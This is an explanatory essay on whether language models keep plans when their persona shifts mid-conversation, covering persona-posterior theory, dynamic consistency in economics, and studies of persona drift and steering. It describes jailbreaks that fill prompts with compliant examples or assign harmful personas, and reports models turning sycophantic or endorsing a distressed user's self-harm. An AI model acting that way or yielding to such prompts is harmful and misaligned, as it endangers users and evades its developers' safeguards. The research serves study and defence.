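# Whether a language model keeps to its plans when its persona shifts mid-conversation

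## What are a persona posterior and a dynamically inconsistent plan?

A large language model is a neural network that, given a passage, assigns a probability to every token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) that might come next. People wrote most of the text on which developers train these networks, so good prediction depends partly on inferring what sort of person is writing. Several researchers therefore describe a language model as a simulator of characters, or personas, with probabilities spread over the personas it might be voicing at any moment. These probabilities, called the persona posterior, change as a conversation goes on. In economics, an agent is dynamically inconsistent if it settles on the best plan it can find and then does something else when the time comes. A language model might likewise abandon a plan it made at the start of a conversation if a persona with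 different goals has become the most likely one by the end.

### Characters in a text predictor

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a language model as a conditional probability distribution, P(next token | all tokens so far). To produce text, software draws one token from the distribution, appends it to the passage and runs the model again on the longer passage. A paragraph takes a few hundred of these steps.

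A model's context is the text it can currently read. In a chat, the context contains the developer's instructions, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies, and it grows with every turn. An episode is one continuous conversation or task. The network's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, stay fixed throughout an episode. If a model behaves differently in its fiftieth reply than in its first, the cause is therefore text added to the context or randomness in how its output is sampled.

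Representing characters can help a text predictor predict what comes next. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) demonstrates this with an imagined encyclopedia written by three kinds of author in equal numbers. Two groups each believe their own set of propositions, and the third believes both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has a single author. The encyclopedia as a whole is incoherent, but a predictor that has read half an article will do much better on the other half if it can tell which kind of author is writing.

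Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles, each ten propositions long, with no information about their authors. Of the articles it then generated, 31% fitted one camp, 33% fitted the other, and 36% could only have come from the credulous group. A simple classifier identified the author type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for one camp, it generated that camp's propositions 89% of the time.

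Andreas stresses that the network begins each article with no commitment to any set of beliefs. Each sampled token adds information about the supposed author, which then constrains the rest of the article. He is careful about how far this applies to real models, which infer authors less cleanly. In one of his samples, from a version of GPT-3, the narrator says they never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, but also that their mother always made it for them as a child.

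Shanahan and his co-authors applied the idea to chatbots, using the game of twenty questions as an analogy. A person answering the questions picks an object and sticks to it, but they argue that a chatbot never picks one. It gives answers that fit its earlier answers, and at the end it names an object that fits them all. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. Shanahan and his colleagues think a chatbot's character works like the secret object. The model holds a distribution over characters and refines it as the dialogue proceeds, more like an improviser than an actor with a script. They call the characters simulacra and the system that produces them a simulator, terms they take from the pseudonymous writer janus, who proposed them in 2022. They do not claim that the network represents the characters explicitly. They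 also mention that the missing object is easy to supply by having the chatbot write one down in notes hidden from the user. The note stays in the context and constrains later answers as any other text does.

Their subject was the base model, the network as it stands after it has learned to predict its training corpus (pre-training) and before developers adjust it further. Commercial assistants go through a second phase, post-training, in which developers change the weights so that the replies of a character called the Assistant come closer to what they want. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, a post that the AI developer Anthropic published in February 2026, extend the picture to this phase. They claim no originality for the general idea, but their statement of it is the most explicit one:

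- Pre-training teaches the network a distribution over personas, and with it a range of hypotheses about what the Assistant is like: helpful, rude, manipulative.
- Post-training updates that distribution. Each training example pairs an input with a reply. Hypotheses on which the Assistant would give that reply gain weight, and hypotheses on which it would not lose weight.
- The result is a posterior distribution over Assistant personas. Since it is still a distribution, chance and the information supplied at runtime continue to affect which persona appears in a given conversation.
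- The Assistant's traits are a key determinant of how the finished product behaves.

The third item matters most for plans. On this account, post-training narrows the range of characters without reducing it to one, and the context still changes how likely each remaining character is. Marks and colleagues apply this to a known way of breaking a model's safeguards, in which a user fills the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. The examples provide overwhelming evidence that the Assistant in this conversation complies with everything.

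How fully personas explain a model's behavior is an open question. On one extreme view, the network has its own aims and plays the Assistant to achieve them. On the opposite view, the network is a neutral engine that runs the Assistant, much as an operating system runs a program. If the first view were right, the network's aims might stay stable while its personas shift, and probabilities over personas would poorly predict the system's long-run behavior. The rest of the argument about plans is based on something closer to the second view.

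### The posterior and Bayes' rule

The persona posterior is the set of probabilities over personas that a model's training and the context so far jointly imply. The word "posterior" comes from Bayes' rule, which fixes how probabilities should change with evidence. The rule is easiest to use in terms of odds. Take two personas, a cautious adviser C and a bold one B. When new text arrives,

$$\frac{P(C \mid \text{text})}{P(B \mid \text{text})} = \frac{P(C)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(\text{text} \mid C)}{P(\text{text} \mid B)}$$

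The odds after the text equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the text is under one persona than under the other. (All these probabilities also depend on the earlier context, which the formula omits to keep it short.)

Suppose the context so far puts probability 0.8 on C and 0.2 on B, so the odds are 4 to 1 for C. If the next stretch of conversation is 16 times as probable under B as under C, the odds become 1 to 4 and the probability of C drops to 0.2. These ratios multiply as text accumulates, so four sentences are enough to reach 16 if each is twice as probable under B as under C, given the text before it.

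Andreas's encyclopedia allows a rough check on whether a network can behave as the rule prescribes. If the two camps' sets of propositions are equally large and do not overlap, and each token is one proposition, then a credulous author draws from a pool twice the size. Any given proposition is therefore half as probable from that author as from a member of the camp that believes it. Five propositions in a row from one camp's set make the odds 32 to 1 for a member of that camp over a credulous author, while a single proposition from the rival set shows that the author is credulous. Even a perfect reasoner would misjudge the one credulous article in sixteen whose first five propositions all come from the same set. Credulous authors write a third of the articles, so the best possible accuracy is about 98%, which Andreas's classifier achieved. This agreement depends on the assumptions above,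 and the network is a toy. Nobody can list the personas of a deployed model, let alone the probability of each sentence under each of them, so the posterior is an idealisation there. Experiments are needed to find out whether real personas shift this far within a conversation.

### Plans that do not hold

The economist Robert Strotz raised the problem of broken plans in its modern form in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). He imagined someone who plans his consumption over the coming years to get the most satisfaction, as judged today. Strotz concluded that if this person is free to reconsider later, he will generally not keep to the plan, even if his desires and means turn out exactly as he expected.

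The cause is the way he discounts the future. Suppose that in 1956 he gives that year's pleasures a weight of 1, the next year's 0.5 and the following year's 0.4. He counts 1957 as 1.25 times as important as 1958 and plans to divide his savings accordingly. When 1957 arrives, it has a weight of 1 and 1958 has a weight of 0.5. Because 1957 now matters twice as much to him as 1958, he spends more than he planned, even though he has learned nothing new. Strotz showed that when weights depend in this way on distance from the present, only a constant discount rate prevents this inconsistency, because the relative importance of any two years then stays the same.

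An agent is dynamically consistent if, at each later point, it does what the best plan made earlier prescribed for that point.

Decision theorists have used this requirement mainly to defend expected-utility maximisation, which means picking the option with the highest probability-weighted value on one fixed scale. Peter Hammond, whose web page *Rational Individual Choice and Consequentialism* collects abstracts of his papers, gave the best-known argument in 1988. He drew a decision problem as a tree of successive choices and chance events, and required that behaviour in any later part of the tree agree with behaviour in the whole. If the agent also considers only consequences, whatever the shape of the tree, and its choices satisfy a continuity condition, it must maximise expected utility. Critics have attacked the premises, but the assumption of one agent with one set of tastes matters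 more for personas. Even if C and B each maximised expected utility perfectly, a system that shifted from C to B could still abandon its plans. Hammond found in a 1976 paper that when tastes change, actual choices are likely to depart from planned ones.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* uses the story of Ulysses to set out the different ways an agent can respond to such changes. Ulysses must sail past the island of the sirens on his way home. He would most like to do so unbound. His second choice is to be tied to the mast, which would be somewhat humiliating, and his last is to stay on the island forever. He knows that once he hears the sirens' song, he will want to stay.

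A naive chooser ignores the coming change in what he wants and assumes he can follow any plan. A naive Ulysses sails unbound, because that plan would turn out best if he kept to it, and ends up on the island. A sophisticated chooser works backwards from what he will want later and rules out the plans he would not follow, so a sophisticated Ulysses has himself tied to the mast. Strotz had already described both characters. His "spendthrift" is naive, and his prudent man either binds himself in advance or picks the best plan among those he will obey. A resolute chooser, in suitable cases, sticks to the strategy he first judged best. According to the encyclopedia, Ulysses's case is not suitable because the song changes what he wants, so a resolute Ulysses also has himself tied to the mast.

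An agent could avoid dynamic inconsistency by sticking to its plan regardless, which is called resolute choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions this solution. Choosing against all one's present preferences for the sake of an old plan seems to contradict what it means to have a preference, and someone who cares about keeping commitments should already have counted that when evaluating the outcomes. Defenders of resolute choice mostly have in mind agents whose tastes don't change but violate one of the axioms of expected utility. Applying the term to a system whose personas change means stretching it to cover sticking to a plan even after the tastes behind it have changed.

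### From a posterior to a choice

Turning a posterior over personas into an action requires a rule. At least three rules could do this, and they differ more than they first appear to.

Under the **sampling rule**, the system draws each output from a mixture of what the personas would say, weighted by the posterior. If the posterior puts 0.8 on C, the system acts as C would about four times in five. Under the **averaging rule**, the system computes each option's expected utility for each persona, averages these utilities across personas using the posterior as weights, and chooses the option with the highest average. Under the **top-persona rule**, the system acts as the currently most probable persona would.

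Averaging differs from the other methods because it can select an option that no persona would choose. Suppose C has probability 0.6 and B has 0.4. Each values its own favourite at 10 and the other's at 0, and both value a compromise at 7. The averages are 6 for C's favourite, 4 for B's and 7 for the compromise, so averaging selects the compromise, although C and B would each choose their own favourite. Averaging also needs a common scale on which C's 10 and B's 10 mean the same. Strotz faced a version of this problem within a single person when he described the individual over time as "an infinity of individuals", which raises the familiar difficulties of comparing one person's satisfactions with another's.

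Real systems come closest to the sampling rule. In the loop that Shanahan and his colleagues describe, the system draws each token at random from the model's distribution and adds it to the context, where it counts as further evidence. Some systems instead always take the most probable token, a setting called greedy decoding, which Andreas used for the samples in his paper. This resembles the top-persona rule, but the most probable token need not come from the most probable persona. Neither procedure computes an average of utilities. The averaging rule is still the natural one for studying plans, because it makes the system an expected-utility maximiser at any fixed moment, so any fault must lie in how its choices at different moments fit together.

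Personas C and B disagree about what a user should do with some savings. Option X leaves the money in a deposit account, and option Y puts it all into a single company's shares. On a common scale, C values X at 10 and Y at 0, while B values X at 0 and Y at 10. At the start of the conversation, the posterior probability is 0.8 for C and 0.2 for B. The average value of X is therefore 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 and that of Y is 2, so the plan is to carry out X at the end of the conversation. The text added as the conversation continues is 16 times more likely under B than under C.

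| Rule | At the start (0.8 on C) | At the end (0.2 on C) |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | X with probability 0.8 | X with probability 0.2 |
| Averaging | X, by 8 to 2 | Y, by 8 to 2 |
| Top-persona | X | Y |

Any likelihood ratio above 4 would have reversed the averages. A naive planner would announce X at the start and recommend Y at the end. A sophisticated planner would foresee the risk and might move the money into the deposit account at once. A resolute planner would still recommend X at the end.

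The arithmetic is correct at both the start and the end of the conversation, which makes the case hard to judge. An investor who plans to hold a share for ten years, but sells it when the company's accounts turn out to be forged, has dropped a plan, and nobody would call her inconsistent. Ulysses on the island has also dropped a plan, and calling him inconsistent seems fair. Is the switch from X to Y more like the investor's change of plan or Ulysses's?

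## Does a model's persona shift within a conversation?

The savings example assumed that a conversation could multiply the odds between two personas by 16. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption by changing the text in a model's context and recording what the model writes, what it chooses and what happens inside the network. A plan is at risk only if the new persona wants something different, so the results that matter here are those that show a change in aims, not just in tone. An adviser who turns chatty or sentimental but still prefers the deposit account will still carry out the plan.

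### Text that should not matter

In an early demonstration, *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023) gave a 2023 version of ChatGPT two psychology questionnaires, one on ten personal values, such as power and benevolence, and one on six cultural values. Before each question they placed text unrelated to values, either the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article on a music genre or a short chat about chess, grammar or jokes. In another version, they kept the content the same and reformatted the question as computer code. They repeated each questionnaire 50 times with the answer options in different orders.

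In a study by Kovač and colleagues, the topic of a chat significantly changed a language model's questionnaire scores on all sixteen values, and so did the format. Paragraphs about music changed thirteen of them. Asking the questions in C++ code instead of in a chat lowered the score for benevolence. The researchers judged these changes to be larger than those that years of development produce in people, and proposed thinking of a language model as a "superposition of perspectives" instead of an individual. Values are closer to aims than to tone, but the study only measured which values the model professed and didn't give it any tasks.

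A paragraph about reggae could also affect a model in ways that have nothing to do with inferring a character. Feng and Radmard (2025), in *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes*, a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, tried to isolate the inference. Their method had four steps:

1. They instructed a model to play either a well-behaved assistant or one that gives bad advice in a single area, such as medicine, finance or sport, and had it answer questions in that role.
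2. They then asked it nonsensical yes-or-no questions, such as whether teaspoons would whistle symphonies when magnets learn origami, and recorded the odds of "yes" under each persona.
3. They kept the questions on which the two personas differed most, and paired each with the answer that one of the personas was relatively more likely to give.
4. They pasted these questions and answers into a fresh context, without any persona instruction, and measured how probable the model now found good and bad advice written in advance.

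In most cases, answers taken from the badly behaved persona made bad advice more probable than random answers to the same questions did. Only the pattern of yeses and noes could have caused the difference. *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* attributes the effect to a tendency towards self-consistency, in which the model continues as the sort of character who would have given those answers. This is close to the odds formula, in which each answer contributes a likelihood ratio. The experimenters picked the questions with the largest ratios.

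Radmard (2025) reports that the effect reversed in Mistral Small 24B, one of the two models, when the experimenters removed the persona instruction from the first step but left the dangerous advice in place. Radmard suggests that the model may have adopted a "defensive" persona after reading bad advice that nothing in the context explained. In the other model, Llama 3.1 8B, the answers hardly affected financial advice. The experimenters measured readiness to give harmful advice, which is more than a matter of tone. But they measured it through the probability of prepared texts, after selecting questions to make the effect as large as possible, so the results give little indication of how far an ordinary conversation would shift a model.

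### Persona directions

Other researchers look for the persona inside the network. As a network processes a token, each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. To find a persona direction, *v*, researchers average the activations over many replies in which the model shows some character, then subtract the average over replies in which it does not. Projecting new activations *h* onto this direction gives a single number, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩, which indicates how far the model has moved towards that character. Researchers can also add *v* to the activations while the model is writing, which is called steering. If the character then appears in the text, the direction influences behaviour rather than merely accompanying it.

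Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), a summary of work by Chen and colleagues, describes an automated version of the method. Given a trait's name and description, the software writes prompts that bring out the trait and its opposite, then computes the direction from the replies. The researchers mainly studied evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and a tendency to make up facts, in two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Steering towards "evil" made the models write about unethical acts. When the researchers gave the models instructions that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, the projection before the reply began predicted how strongly the reply would show the trait.

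Of the traits Chen and colleagues examined, evil is the closest to an aim, while politeness and humour are matters of manner. The shifts in this test came from explicit instructions, so it shows that text in the context can move a model along a persona direction, but not that models drift that way unprompted.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped personas on a larger scale. They had three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, from consultant to leviathan. In each role, the models answered 240 questions under five different instructions. Another model discarded out-of-character replies, and the researchers averaged each model's activations over the remaining replies for each role. They then looked for the directions along which these averages varied most.

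The leading direction was almost the same in all three models. Roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant were at one end, and roles such as bard, ghost and leviathan were at the other. The models' default character was very close to the consultant end. Lu and colleagues therefore defined an "Assistant Axis" as the average activations of the default Assistant minus the average across the roles. When they steered Qwen away from the Assistant and told it to be a debugger, it stopped introducing itself as a language model and claimed to be Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience.

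### Conversations that pull a model off the axis

Lu and colleagues used the axis to track a model's persona through conversations of up to 15 turns, with other AI models playing the user. They ran 100 conversations each in coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI. The three models stayed within the Assistant's usual range in coding and writing, but in therapy and philosophy they moved steadily away from the Assistant and ended much further from it, whichever AI played the user. The messages that most often led to replies far from the Assistant were those that pressed the model to reflect on its own nature, asked what its experience was like, disclosed emotional distress or requested a particular literary voice.

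The latest user message alone accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mainly on the most recent message and much less on its previous position. This fits poorly with the idea that evidence about the persona steadily accumulates, although the latest message partly reflects the earlier conversation.

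A model whose persona follows the latest message can also return to its Assistant persona. In one test, an instruction gave Qwen the persona of a broker of insider-trading tips, and it answered unethical questions freely. After a series of ordinary requests for explanations, its projection was back in the Assistant's range. When the user then asked how to get a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs.

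Lu and colleagues tested whether movement along the axis changes what the model is trying to do. They gave Qwen a role, let it answer one unrelated question, and then made a harmful request, using 2,750 openings and 440 requests. The further the first reply was from the Assistant, the more often the model complied with the harmful request, with a correlation between 0.39 and 0.52. But the angel and demon roles were at a similar distance from the Assistant, and the demon complied far more often. The axis measures how far a model is from the Assistant but does not show which persona has taken over, and a distant persona could still share every aim that matters to a plan.

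The transcripts are more troubling than the correlations. Llama began one conversation by describing its role as giving assistance and ended it by endorsing a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. If the Assistant's aim was the user's welfare, another aim replaced it. Alternatively, the model may have wanted to please the user throughout, and only the user's wishes changed. Lu and colleagues describe Qwen's behaviour in a similar conversation, about a user's delusions, as sycophantic. An observer who sees only the transcript cannot easily tell whether the model's aim changed or only its circumstances did.

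Lu and colleagues also tried to prevent the drift with a method they call activation capping. At chosen layers, they replaced the activations *h* as follows, where *v* is the Assistant Axis and *τ* a threshold:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

The formula changes the activations only when the projection is below *τ*, raising it to *τ* and leaving the rest of the activations alone. The researchers set *τ* at the 25th percentile of the projections in their recorded replies, which is about the average for Assistant replies. They tested Qwen and Llama on 1,100 prompts that assign a persona to elicit harmful answers. Such prompts succeed 65% to 89% of the time on unmodified models. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

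Limiting drift through capping reduced the harmful behaviour, which is good evidence that drift contributes to it. A substantial share of harmful replies remained, so drift along this one axis is unlikely to be the whole cause. The experiments used simulated users and fairly small models without extended reasoning. Lu and colleagues leave it to future work to connect personas with profiles of preferences and values, which is the connection that matters most for plans.

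Coding kept these models close to the Assistant for 15 turns, but in *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) found drift in real coding sessions that were far longer. They copied the context at several points in a session, asked each copy an unrelated question about the model itself, and scored the answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully like the trained assistant). They also asked the same questions after meaningless filler of equal length. After text from one 9,643-step session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower than after filler. For example, a model that would normally deny having preferences might name Python as its favourite programming language.

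Ding and colleagues define drift as a change in the manner of a model's replies and make no claim about a hidden persona. The drift was often present at the earliest point they measured and did not build up gradually. Text from unrelated sessions caused about as much drift, so the history of any particular session was not responsible. The looser tone did not make the work worse. When models continued the same task, those with the real session in context made more faithful tool calls, which the researchers attributed to the task information it contained. A model that starts expressing preferences, such as liking Python, may still be trying to fix the same bug.

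### Changed answers and changed choices

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured models' choices as well as their statements, which came closer to measuring their aims. They asked a model a question, gave it an activity that filled its context, and then asked again. In one set of experiments, models debated or tried to persuade each other about safety questions and moral dilemmas. In another, models read up to 80,000 words of political writing, or researched the subject on the web, before answering survey questions on topics such as gun control. To measure choices, Geng and colleagues gave the model a task and a set of tools, so that picking a tool meant taking a side. The table gives the percentage of statements and choices that changed.

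| Model | Statements after debate | Choices after debate | Statements after reading | Choices after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |

The share of its statements that GPT-5 changed rose to 72.7% under persuasion with relevant facts. Web research had weaker effects than reading and changed only 1.7% of GPT-5's statements, which might be due to chance.

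The models' stated views and their choices shifted differently. After debate, Claude changed its choices more often than its stated views, while GPT-5 changed its stated views more often. When Geng and colleagues varied the number of rounds of persuasion, stated views shifted early and then levelled off, while choices kept changing up to the tenth round. Asking a model halfway through a conversation whether it still holds its original view may therefore poorly predict what it will do.

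These are the clearest signs of changed aims so far, but some of the changes may be ordinary learning. A good argument can change a model's answer without changing its aims. Geng and colleagues tried to separate the effect of information from that of general framing by blanking out the sentences most relevant to each question. After they blanked out the 200 most relevant sentences in conservative texts, Grok 4 still changed its answer 90% of the time. They infer that the text's overall framing drives the shift. That would fit the persona account well, since a long conservative book makes it more likely that the next speaker is conservative.

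The study's figures weaken the inference. Giving Grok 4 only the 50 most relevant sentences from the text also changed its answer 90% of the time, so either the framing or the information seems to have been enough for this model. DeepSeek, the other model tested, changed few answers under most conditions. The study shows that context can change choices, but it does not show how much of the change came from a different persona and how much from new reasons.

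### Is there a posterior at all?

Even a real shift of persona need not follow Bayes' rule. In *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents*, Madden (2025) argues that a language model has no posterior to update, because it has fixed weights and a procedure for drawing random tokens, but no explicit representation of uncertainty and no mechanism for revising beliefs. Madden makes this argument to warn social scientists against treating a model's answers as if they came from a sample of real people.

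One reply is that the persona posterior describes the model's behaviour and doesn't have to be stored anywhere in the network. The model's weights are fixed, but it can still return different probabilities in different contexts, because the context is an input. The description is a good one if the probabilities of the model's continuations change with the context as they would for someone updating on who is speaking. Madden acknowledges a leading theory of this kind, in which a model infers a hidden concept from its prompt and responds accordingly.

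*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) trained a simple classifier on a model's activations to predict, before the model answered, whether its answer would be truthful. The classifier did no better than guessing on the opening instruction, which was the same for every question, but it improved as the model read the question and did best at the end. The model seems to gradually form a representation of which sort of speaker should answer, though the classifier may have picked up on the question's style or a false assumption in it.

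Madden's other argument is harder to answer because it concerns behaviour. Imagine a model predicting survey respondents whose order carries no information. After seeing 50 answers, a Bayesian should give the same forecast for the 51st respondent as for the 100th:

$$P(Z_{51}=z \mid Z_{1:50}) = P(Z_{100}=z \mid Z_{1:50})$$

The martingale property requires that a forecaster's later forecasts not shift on average when it fills in missing answers with its own guesses, because those guesses contain no new information. Madden reports that Falck and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B for this property and found that the models' forecasts drifted, especially in longer sequences. Models with extensive instruction tuning generally did worse than less-tuned ones.

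The models failed a test of what they predict, so the failure counts against Bayesian updating even if a posterior need not be stored. It does not carry over directly to personas, because the order of remarks in a conversation usually matters. It is still a good reason to treat exact Bayesian updating as an idealisation and to ask how closely real models approximate it.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, put numbers on the approximation. They filled a model's context with up to 128 questions asking whether it would say a given statement, each answered as a particular persona would. The personas included a psychopath, a narcissist and a moral nihilist. They then measured the probability that Llama 3.1 8B would answer the next question in the same character. In some runs they also steered the model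 along a persona direction, with strength *m*. They modelled the log odds of the persona after *N* examples as

$$\log \text{odds} = b + a\,m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here *b* is the odds before any examples, *a* is the effect of steering, and *γ* is the weight of the evidence. *α* discounts later examples. If *α* were zero, every example would add the same amount to the log odds, as Bayes' rule requires for independent pieces of evidence of equal strength.

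Suppose that *b* = −4, *γ* = 0.8 and *α* = 0.5, with no steering. The persona's probability starts at 2% and reaches 8% after four examples, 31% after 16, 69% after 36 and 98% after 100. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds reduces the number of examples needed to reach 50% from 25 to about six. The log odds rise smoothly, but someone watching the answers would see little change at first and then a rapid switch of character.

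The fitted model predicted behaviour at steering strengths left out of the fitting, with an average correlation of 0.98 between predicted and actual probabilities. It also predicted how many examples the switch would take. An S-shaped curve with four adjustable numbers can fit many patterns, so the more impressive result is that the effects of examples and steering add together in the log odds. Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages rather than individual replies, compared one persona with its absence, and used small models. Their discount also makes repeated evidence count for less than it would if each example were independent. The language models only described their character, for example by agreeing that they would do whatever it takes to get what they want, and did not have to choose what to do.

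Some drift may involve no new evidence. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes a rival explanation from Li and colleagues (2024), who suggested that as a conversation grows, models pay less attention to the instructions that set up the persona. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), Li and colleagues saw significant drift within eight rounds when Llama 2 70B talked to itself. *Tracing the Persona Circuit* similarly reports that role-playing models often slip back into the generic assistant when the requested character is present but too weak. A Bayesian would not forget an instruction this way, because if it is still in the context, its likelihood ratio should count as much in the eighth round as in the first. A plan could therefore lose the persona behind it even though nobody had said anything against that persona.

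Marks and colleagues list further behaviour that fits awkwardly with their own account. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its private reasoning but began its reply by saying the sum was wrong, then apologised and said it was right. People rarely contradict themselves over a simple fact, and the model had received no new information. Marks and colleagues guess that the network was combining two incompatible ideas of the Assistant, one who is knowledgeable and one who says "no" to simple yes-or-no sums, perhaps suspecting a trick. They compare this to an actor with inconsistent stage directions. They also discuss meaningless strings of characters that make models comply with harmful requests, which they regard as bugs that spoil the performance of the character.

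Each of these explanations is plausible, but a theory that attributes every uncharacteristic act to a poor performance is difficult to refute. The explanations also complicate any test of whether a model keeps to its plans, because a model might abandon the deposit account through the kind of glitch that made Haiku deny a correct sum, without any change in the probabilities of its personas.

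## When does a change in the posterior break a plan?

Suppose a model has no such glitches and updates its persona posterior exactly by Bayes' rule. In the savings example, it plans to recommend the deposit account (X), reads text that is 16 times as probable under the bold adviser B as under the cautious adviser C, and then recommends the shares (Y). This looks like a broken plan only because the example included just two plans, recommending X at the end or recommending Y at the end. The model could also have planned to read the text first and let its recommendation depend on it.

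### A switch that was part of the plan

The decisive stretch of text, the signal s, appears with probability 0.05 if the persona is C and 0.8 if it is B, which gives the likelihood ratio of 16. With an initial probability of 0.8 for C, the model should assign s a probability of 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.2. If s appears, the probability of C falls to 0.04/0.2 = 0.2, as before. If s does not appear, the probability of C rises to 0.76/0.8 = 0.95. The average of these two results, weighted by how often each occurs, is 0.8, so the posterior is calibrated in the sense that its expected change is zero.

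With one signal and two options, there are four possible plans. The table gives their values on the common scale.

| Plan | Value if C | Value if B | Average at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always X | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Always Y | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Y after s, otherwise X | 9.5 | 8 | 9.2 |
| X after s, otherwise Y | 0.5 | 2 | 0.8 |

The best plan at the start already includes switching from X to Y if the model reads s, so a model that reads s and still recommends X departs from the plan.

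The result does not depend on these numbers. Write θ for the persona whose values count, and treat it as an unknown fact, in the way an investor treats the honesty of a company's accounts. A plan *f* assigns an option *f*(*t*) to every text *t* that might arrive. Its value at the start is

$$V(f) = \sum_\theta P(\theta) \sum_t P(t \mid \theta)\, U_\theta(f(t))$$

Bayes' rule allows P(θ)P(t | θ) to be rewritten as P(t)P(θ | t), so the same value can be grouped by text:

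$$V(f) = \sum_t P(t) \left[ \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid t)\, U_\theta(f(t)) \right]$$

This regrouping uses the law of total expectation, which says that an overall average equals the sum of the averages for each case, each weighted by its probability. Each bracket depends only on the option that the plan assigns to one text, so the best plan has the best option in every bracket whose text has some chance of arriving. After reading *t*, the averaging rule maximises exactly the bracket for *t*, so the updated system chooses the same option as the original plan. In the example, the brackets are worth 8 after *s* and 9.5 otherwise, so the overall average is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 9.5 = 9.2. For a conversation with many choices, we apply the argument to the last choice first and work backwards.

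Economists have long relied on this result. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, call dynamic consistency the main justification for Bayesian updating. They also prove a converse, that only Bayes' rule guarantees consistency among rules that keep the agent an expected-utility maximiser with the same utilities and that ignore which options are available. Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, gives a related proof for agents whose probabilities are purely subjective.

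Updating too little can break a plan, as updating too much can. If s lowered the probability of C only from 0.8 to 0.6, the model would value X at 6 and Y at 4. It would then recommend X, breaking the plan it had ranked best.

The analysis above describes an ideal reasoner. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) notes that pretrained models often fail at tasks such as inferring a user's hidden preferences. Special training can make a model's choices look Bayesian, but many different beliefs lead to the same choice, so the model could be doing some other computation. A model that recommends Y after s may not have weighed any personas, and it might behave quite differently after an unfamiliar signal.

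### Why fixed weights can be the mistake

A developer who disliked shifting priorities might fix them, giving C's aims a weight of 0.8 for the whole episode. Research on machines with several owners shows that fixed weights can have drawbacks.

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two people, Alice and Bob, who jointly commission a machine. Before it starts, they must agree on its policy, a complete rule for what to do after every possible history. They want different things and also expect the machine to observe different things. A sensible pair would look for a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning that no other policy is better for one of them without being worse for the other. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, if they share the same beliefs, such a policy maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. Critch shows that if their beliefs differ,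 the weights generally have to move. The argument has three steps:

1. Alice and Bob each judge a policy by their own beliefs. Because the machine can also pick between policies at random, the achievable pairs of expected utilities form a convex shape. Any pair on its Pareto-optimal edge maximises *w*₁ × (Alice's expected utility) + *w*₂ × (Bob's expected utility) for some starting weights.
2. The same sum is the value of the policy in a single imaginary problem. A hidden coin lands on Alice's side with probability *w*₁, in which case the world works as she believes and her utility counts. Otherwise the world works as Bob believes and his utility counts.
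3. The best policy for a problem with a hidden coin updates on the coin by Bayes' rule. Each person's weight therefore becomes proportional to their starting weight times the probability they gave to what the machine has observed:

$$w_j(\text{now}) \propto w_j \times P_j(\text{observations} \mid \text{actions})$$

The last step is the consistency proof again, with the coin in place of the persona.

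Critch illustrates the theorem with a robot that must give a cake to Alice, give it to Bob, or split it evenly between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, which is better than the 20 from an even split. No fixed weights can produce this policy, because the robot always splits the cake if Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, and always gives it to the same person if her weight is outside that range. Weights that start equal and follow the formula do produce it. A red cake raises Alice's weight to 0.9, so giving her the whole cake is worth 27, compared with 20 for splitting it.

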